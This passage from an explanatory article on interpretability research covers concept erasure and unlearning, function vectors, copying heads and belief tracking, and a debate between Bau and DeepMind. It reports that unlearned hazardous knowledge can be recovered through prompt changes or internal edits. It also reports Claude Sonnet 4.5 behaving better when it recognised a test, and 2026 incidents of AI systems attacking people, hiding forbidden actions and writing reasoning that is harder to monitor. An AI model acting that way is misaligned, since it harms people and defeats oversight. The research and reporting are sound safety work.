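This finding is compatible with ROME, which does not require a fact to have its own neuron. ROME's key is a pattern over all the neurons in a layer, and its update can change all their outgoing weights. The finding may also help explain why Knowledge Neurons did poorly in the CounterFact table, since that method changes only the weights of selected neurons. But when facts share neurons, it is harder to remove one cleanly. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards "John" both for questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking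 program, and for questions about who wrote one of the Gospels.

### Erasing concepts from image generators

Replacing a fact gives the model a different answer, but with a living artist's style or sexual images, the aim is usually to stop the model from producing them at all. Gandikota, Materzyńska, Fiotto-Kaufman and Bau worked on this kind of removal in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023).

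A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the network takes the noisy picture x and predicts which part of it is noise, either with a prompt c, such as "Van Gogh", or without one. The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the prompt changes the picture, and image generators normally amplify this difference to follow the prompt more closely.

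The team reversed the pull. They kept a frozen copy of the model and trained a second copy so that its prediction for the unwanted concept matched this target:

ε(x, t) − η[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

Here ε is the frozen model's noise prediction, t is the denoising step, and η sets how strongly to push away from the prompt. The term in brackets is the change the prompt makes to that prediction. After training, the prompt "Van Gogh" steers the model away from Van Gogh's style. The method needs none of Van Gogh's paintings because the frozen model already supplies the direction.

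The team chose which weights to train based on what they wanted to erase. To erase an artist's style, they trained the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, so the change mostly affects prompts that name the artist. To erase nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, they trained the other layers.

The team erased the styles of five modern artists and asked people to judge the results. Their method was about as effective at preventing explicit images as training on censored data or using Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the model while it generates. Its main advantage was that it changed the model's weights, so a user who downloaded the model could not undo the change by switching off a filter.

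That argument works only if the concept is really gone. Lab members returned to the question in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), led by Kevin Lu with Gandikota and Bau as coauthors. The paper distinguishes a model that no longer follows a prompt towards a concept from one that has become unlikely to produce the concept by any route. Text prompts alone can't tell these apart, so the team also tested models by giving them part of a picture to complete, altering the denoising process, or guiding it with a separate classifier. A model that resists hostile prompts may still produce the concept with this kind of help.

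Such a result is unsurprising, because the 2023 training target changes how the model responds to a named concept but does not require the model to lose the ability to draw that concept.

### Erasing knowledge from language models

Gandikota, Feucht, Marks and Bau brought the idea back to text in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). Their method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), uses the model itself to judge whether a text shows knowledge of an unwanted subject. In practice, this means comparing how likely each next word is when an introduction presents the text as, say, the work of an expert or of a novice. The training target makes the expert's words less likely:

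new P(word) ∝ P(word) × [P(word | novice) / P(word | expert)]^η

P is the original model's probability, ∝ means "in proportion to", and η again sets the strength. Taking logarithms gives a formula close to the one for images, with the expert's words as the direction to avoid. The team trained a small low-rank change to the weights and used ordinary text to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

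They tested ELM by using it to erase dangerous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, and knowledge of a literary subject. The edited models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions about the erased subjects, kept most of their performance on unrelated tests, and still wrote coherent text. The team also reported that the models strongly resisted adversarial attacks.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) soon challenged the last claim. It compared eight methods and found that simple changes to the prompt could recover knowledge from ELM models, while two other methods, RMU and TAR, held up well. How well a model resists attack depends on which attacks people try. In a controlled study, Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) likewise found that models could pass standard tests of forgetting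 but fail when researchers changed the questions.

In the second of their posts, Shone and Dunlap looked inside publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge. According to 凤凰网, some of these models scored near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, when choosing among four lettered answers. The researchers then ignored the letters and compared the probability of each answer's text. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer was still the most probable on most of the questions that the model had got right before.

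The knowledge was hidden in different ways. In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the answer seemed to form partway through the network before later layers suppressed it. Other models, including those that looked most successful on the ordinary test, worked more like a backdoor, in which cybersecurity text disrupted the internal computation.

For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed a single direction from the hidden states. The correct answer then ranked first for 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. In several models, resetting just a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their old behaviour restored some of the answers.

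ELM, the lab's own method, is not among the six methods the article names, so these numbers are not direct evidence about it. The TAR result still shows the risk of relying on prompts alone, since TAR had looked robust in the 2025 comparison. 凤凰网 also describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts. Accuracy on other facts, which nobody could infer from the first set, returned to 88% of its original level.

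How much this matters depends on who has the weights. If a company runs the model on its own computers, hiding dangerous knowledge may keep most users from getting it. But anyone can retrain an open-weight model or change its neurons, and erasure was supposed to work better than a filter against these users. Bau also coauthored a 2025 position paper titled *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

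Other researchers are trying to make erasure more precise by returning to localization. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that separates a model's weights into parts, finds the ones that encode a concept, and edits only those. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a way to confine dangerous knowledge to a subset of the weights so that developers can remove it after training. Developers then don't have to search for the knowledge, but the method can't be used on a model already trained in the ordinary way.

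## Tracing how a language model carries out a task

Besides recalling facts, a language model has to work out what task a prompt calls for, such as giving the opposite of a word, copying a passage, or answering a question about a character in a story. The lab studies these tasks with causal interventions similar to causal tracing.

### A vector that sets off a task

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A good model completes "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:" with "slow", although the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the internal value that represents the task.

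They first tried something crude. They averaged the hidden state at the last token of many antonym prompts, then added that average to the hidden state for a single word with no examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. But a hidden state holds much besides the task, so the team tried to isolate the attention heads that carry task information to the last token. For antonyms, the procedure goes like this:

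1. Run the model on many correct antonym prompts and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, fast:", so the examples no longer show a consistent task.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and measure how much more likely "slow" becomes.

effect of a head = P(slow | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(slow | shuffled prompt)

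The team did this for every head, averaged the effects over many tasks, and kept the 10 strongest of GPT-J's 448 heads. These heads mostly draw on the answers in the examples. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of their average outputs on antonym prompts:

v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

The team used the same ten heads for every task, and only the averages differ. They added the vector to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. When prompted for the meaning of "fast", GPT-J normally starts to define the word, but with the antonym vector added, it tends to produce "slow". On one prompt of this kind, the vector raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

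The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

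These scores count only the questions that a model gets right when it sees ten proper examples. So the 57.5% is the share of what GPT-J could already do that the vector recovers, and the vector's accuracy on all questions could be lower. Results also varied a lot by task. In one comparison without examples, the vector for capital cities worked 83.2% of the time and the one for past tenses only 19.7%.

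A function vector appears to do more than make certain words more likely. Converted directly into words, the capital-city vector gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", but the antonym vector gives words like "negate" and "destroy", which are not the answers. When the team replaced the antonym vector with one that matched its top 100 words, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. Adding a function vector in the last layers also has little effect, which suggests that it works by triggering computation in the layers that follow.

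Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the team took the vector for "capital of the first item", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The result should make the model answer "Paris". On this task GPT-J scored 60% with the combined vector, against 32% with ten examples in the prompt. The same method mostly failed for the last item's antonym (7%) and French translation (6%), so function vectors don't seem to combine this way in general.

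The study does not explain how the later layers carry out the task once the vector has triggered it. Its tasks are simple, and most have one-word answers. Others have built on the result. According to Feucht and colleagues, whose study comes next, Yin and Steinhardt argued in 2025 that learning from a few examples depends mainly on function vector heads rather than on heads that copy tokens. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses function vectors to test how well models handle negated sentences they have not seen.

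### Copying tokens and copying meanings

A hidden state can also hold information about words the model has not yet produced. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used linear approximations and causal interventions to try to predict tokens two or more places ahead from a single GPT-J hidden state. At some layers, their results matched GPT-J's own later predictions more than 48% of the time.

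*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea to study copying. Earlier researchers had found induction heads, which copy text one token at a time. If "waxwing" appears as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and "w" appears again later, an induction head finds the earlier "w" and makes the model more likely to predict "ax". Copying one token at a time doesn't explain translation very well, because "pommes de terre" and "potatoes" have different numbers of tokens.

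The team suspected that other heads copy the whole word at once. Such a head should make "ax" more likely even before the model has repeated "w". They wrote prompts made up of a string of random tokens, a name, and the same random tokens again. At the end of the prompt, where the name would come next, they copied one head's output into a run whose first half contained different tokens, and measured the probability of the name's second token. To find heads that copy single tokens, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the probability of the first of these. The names came from CounterFact, the set of statements that the ROME team had built.

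The two searches found mostly different heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b). When "windowpane" is about to recur, token heads attend to its first token, "window", while concept heads attend to its last, "ane". This fits the finding from causal tracing that information about a name collects at its last token. A few heads do some of both.

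Next the team disabled each set of heads by fixing their outputs at an average value. The models had to read a list of ten words and then complete a matching list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or plain copies. In Llama-2-7b, disabling concept heads hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms but not copying. Disabling token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate. It could copy ordinary English words with either set disabled.

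Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token heads in Llama-2-7b and asked it to copy a sentence exactly. The model paraphrased it, changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and reordering several phrases. Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote a more compact line of code that does the same thing. The researchers compare this with deep dyslexia, in which a brain injury leaves a person able to grasp a word's meaning but not its spelling. One patient, for example, read "canary" as "parrot".

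Translation also let the team separate concept heads from function vector heads. They took a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and copied the outputs of its top 80 concept heads into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then tended to give the Chinese word for "child". Copying the outputs of function vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the word's meaning. The two groups overlap, and in both Llama models the strongest concept head is also the strongest function vector head.

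Disabling token heads gave less clear results in Pythia, perhaps because it had trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the other models. The separation was also weaker for words that are a single token long. The team chose the number 32 because it produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether, so it doesn't measure how many token heads a model has.

### Keeping track of who believes what

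Stories pose a harder problem, because a character can be wrong or uninformed. Prakash led *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), which studies how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks beliefs in short stories about two characters and two objects. In one example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains.

The mechanism relies on attention, in which a head computes a query at the current token and a key at each earlier token, and copies most from the positions where the two match best. According to the study, the model gives each character, object and drink a label for its order in the story. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink. The hidden state at "beer" comes to hold the labels for Bob, the bottle and beer.

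The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so their labels also reach the end of the question. There they act as a pointer to the matching labels stored at "beer". This is a lookback, and it retrieves the label "first drink". The model then uses that label in another lookback to fetch the word "beer".

The researchers test whether a hidden state holds a label or a word by copying it from one story to another. Suppose a second story has different drinks, and the right answer is its second drink, tea. The researchers copy the hidden state at the end of that story's question into the run on Bob and Carla. The model should then answer "coffee", the second drink in Bob and Carla's story, if the state holds a label, and "tea" if it holds the word. It answers "coffee" when the state is copied in earlier layers and "tea" in later ones, as the account predicts.

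When the story adds that Carla can see Bob, the model has to attribute some of Bob's knowledge to Carla. The study found that the model uses another label, which marks who can see whom, to look back at the information about Bob and update what Carla believes.

These findings come from stories with a fixed, very simple structure, in which order is a convenient way to tell people and objects apart. Novels introduce them far less neatly. The findings also don't show whether the model understands other minds in any deeper sense, since matching labels could be enough to answer these questions.

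Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found a related mechanism for picking items from a list. A few attention heads encode the condition, such as "is a fruit", in their queries, and the team could transfer that condition to another list, format or language and have the model apply it there. Sometimes the model instead checks each item as it reads the list and stores the result with the item.

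### Larger models and ordinary text

Function vectors, lookbacks and filter heads all resemble references in a computer program. The model holds a compact stand-in for a task, an item or a condition, and uses it later. The strongest evidence is that researchers can move the stand-in to a new prompt and predict what the model will do.

The tests go somewhat beyond toy cases. Function vectors worked in a model with 70 billion weights, and the main lookback experiments used a model of the same size. In GPT-J, function vectors also worked in several ordinary sentences, not only in lists of examples. The evidence for concept heads comes only from smaller models, although their effects also appear in normal prose and code. But most of the prompts are short and written for the experiment, and all these models are old by late 2026. None of the studies traces a mechanism through a long chain of written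 reasoning or through an agent's use of tools.

Experiments that disable part of a model can also understate that part's importance, because other parts can make up for the missing one. In the post by Smith, Nanda and others, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lists this "self-repair" among the obstacles to fully reverse-engineering networks. Self-repair is less of a worry for the paraphrasing result, where the effect was large.

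### What is such research for?

In a post on December 1, 2025, DeepMind argued that more interpretability researchers should work directly on making advanced AI safe. Soon afterward, workshop organizers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS asked Bau for an opinion on the post. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) replied by sorting the lab's goals into three perspectives.

From the adversarial perspective, interpretability works like a lie detector, finding gaps between a model's output and its internal knowledge. The empowerment perspective aims to widen human understanding, so that people keep knowing and thinking about things even when machines can do it for them. From the scientific perspective, the goal is to understand what thinking, belief and meaning are, now that people have a second example of intelligence and can take it apart.

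Bau ranks empowerment first and thinks the field does too little of it, but most of the talk defends science. Bau puts function vectors, filter heads and the dual-route work under science. Bau classes the work on beliefs as adversarial, because lying involves intending to create a false belief in someone else. The one paper Bau recommends for empowerment comes from outside the lab. Judging by these examples, the lab has done less work on empowerment than in the other areas.

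The defence relies on the example of Galileo. In 1609 the telescope was obviously useful for spotting ships, and the Venetian Senate doubled Galileo's salary for it. Pointing it at the sky had no practical use, but it revealed the moons of Jupiter and helped change how people saw their place in the universe. A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he had long worked on the great questions of the time. Bau agreed, edited the text and replied that some questions are more important than others. The example is also subject to selection bias, because people rarely tell stories about curious people who found nothing.

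DeepMind's argument starts from that risk. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break hidden states into parts meant to be interpretable by people. They kept improving technical scores, such as how accurately the parts reproduced the original, but Smith and the others now think this taught them little about whether the tools were useful. They learned much more from trying the autoencoders on concrete problems. The tools were good at finding unexpected things inside a model, but simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

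The team now wants every project to be tested on a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for a future one. Their favourite example comes from Anthropic, where researchers repaired a flawed safety test with only a very partial understanding of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in safety tests, but it often recognized that it was being tested. The researchers suppressed this recognition by computing a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracting it from the model's internal values. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

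The post allows for curiosity-driven research. Researchers can explore freely, preferably in a setting that resembles future systems, but should stop after a period set in advance (DeepMind aims for two weeks) and look for an objective test of what they have found. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the post, Nanda says curiosity-driven research is sometimes "incredibly powerful". The team grants that undirected work may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should do it, but expects too many researchers to choose it anyway because they enjoy it.

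One reader of Smith's post answered that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, least of all within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both could be right, but neither point helps a researcher decide which curiosity-driven project to continue.

Anthropic's update of December 3, 2026 makes the practical case more urgent. By then, AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In 2025, DeepMind advised researchers to try reading a model's written reasoning before examining its internals, but that advice looks less safe if models write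 down less of what drives their behavior. Anthropic's team also still does basic science on how models think and generalize.

The two sides agree more than the titles of their essays suggest. Bau commented on a draft of DeepMind's post, and had already co-written *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Todd, Nanda, Lindsey and many others. Neither side wants to rule out research driven by curiosity, and both want experiments that could prove an idea wrong.

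Bau and DeepMind disagree about what makes a true finding worth having. Function vectors, for example, pass DeepMind's check for truth, because Bau's team predicted that adding a vector would change the model's behaviour, and it did. The method also closely resembles the one that exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-J is very different from any future system, so on DeepMind's view the lasting value would lie mostly in the method. Bau thinks learning how a network represents a function is worth the effort even if no one finds a use for it.

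DeepMind and Bau also disagree about how soon research should pay off. DeepMind gives particular weight to the chance that AI could broadly match human abilities within two to five years and wants research that pays off by then, while Bau asks for "good long-term science". The incidents of 2026 strengthen the argument for urgency, but they don't imply that every group should respond the same way. DeepMind tells researchers to follow their comparative advantage, which for a university lab may be slower work on open-weight models. DeepMind would reply that its advice holds outside companies too, since open-weight models also misbehave and the simplest methods need little computing power.
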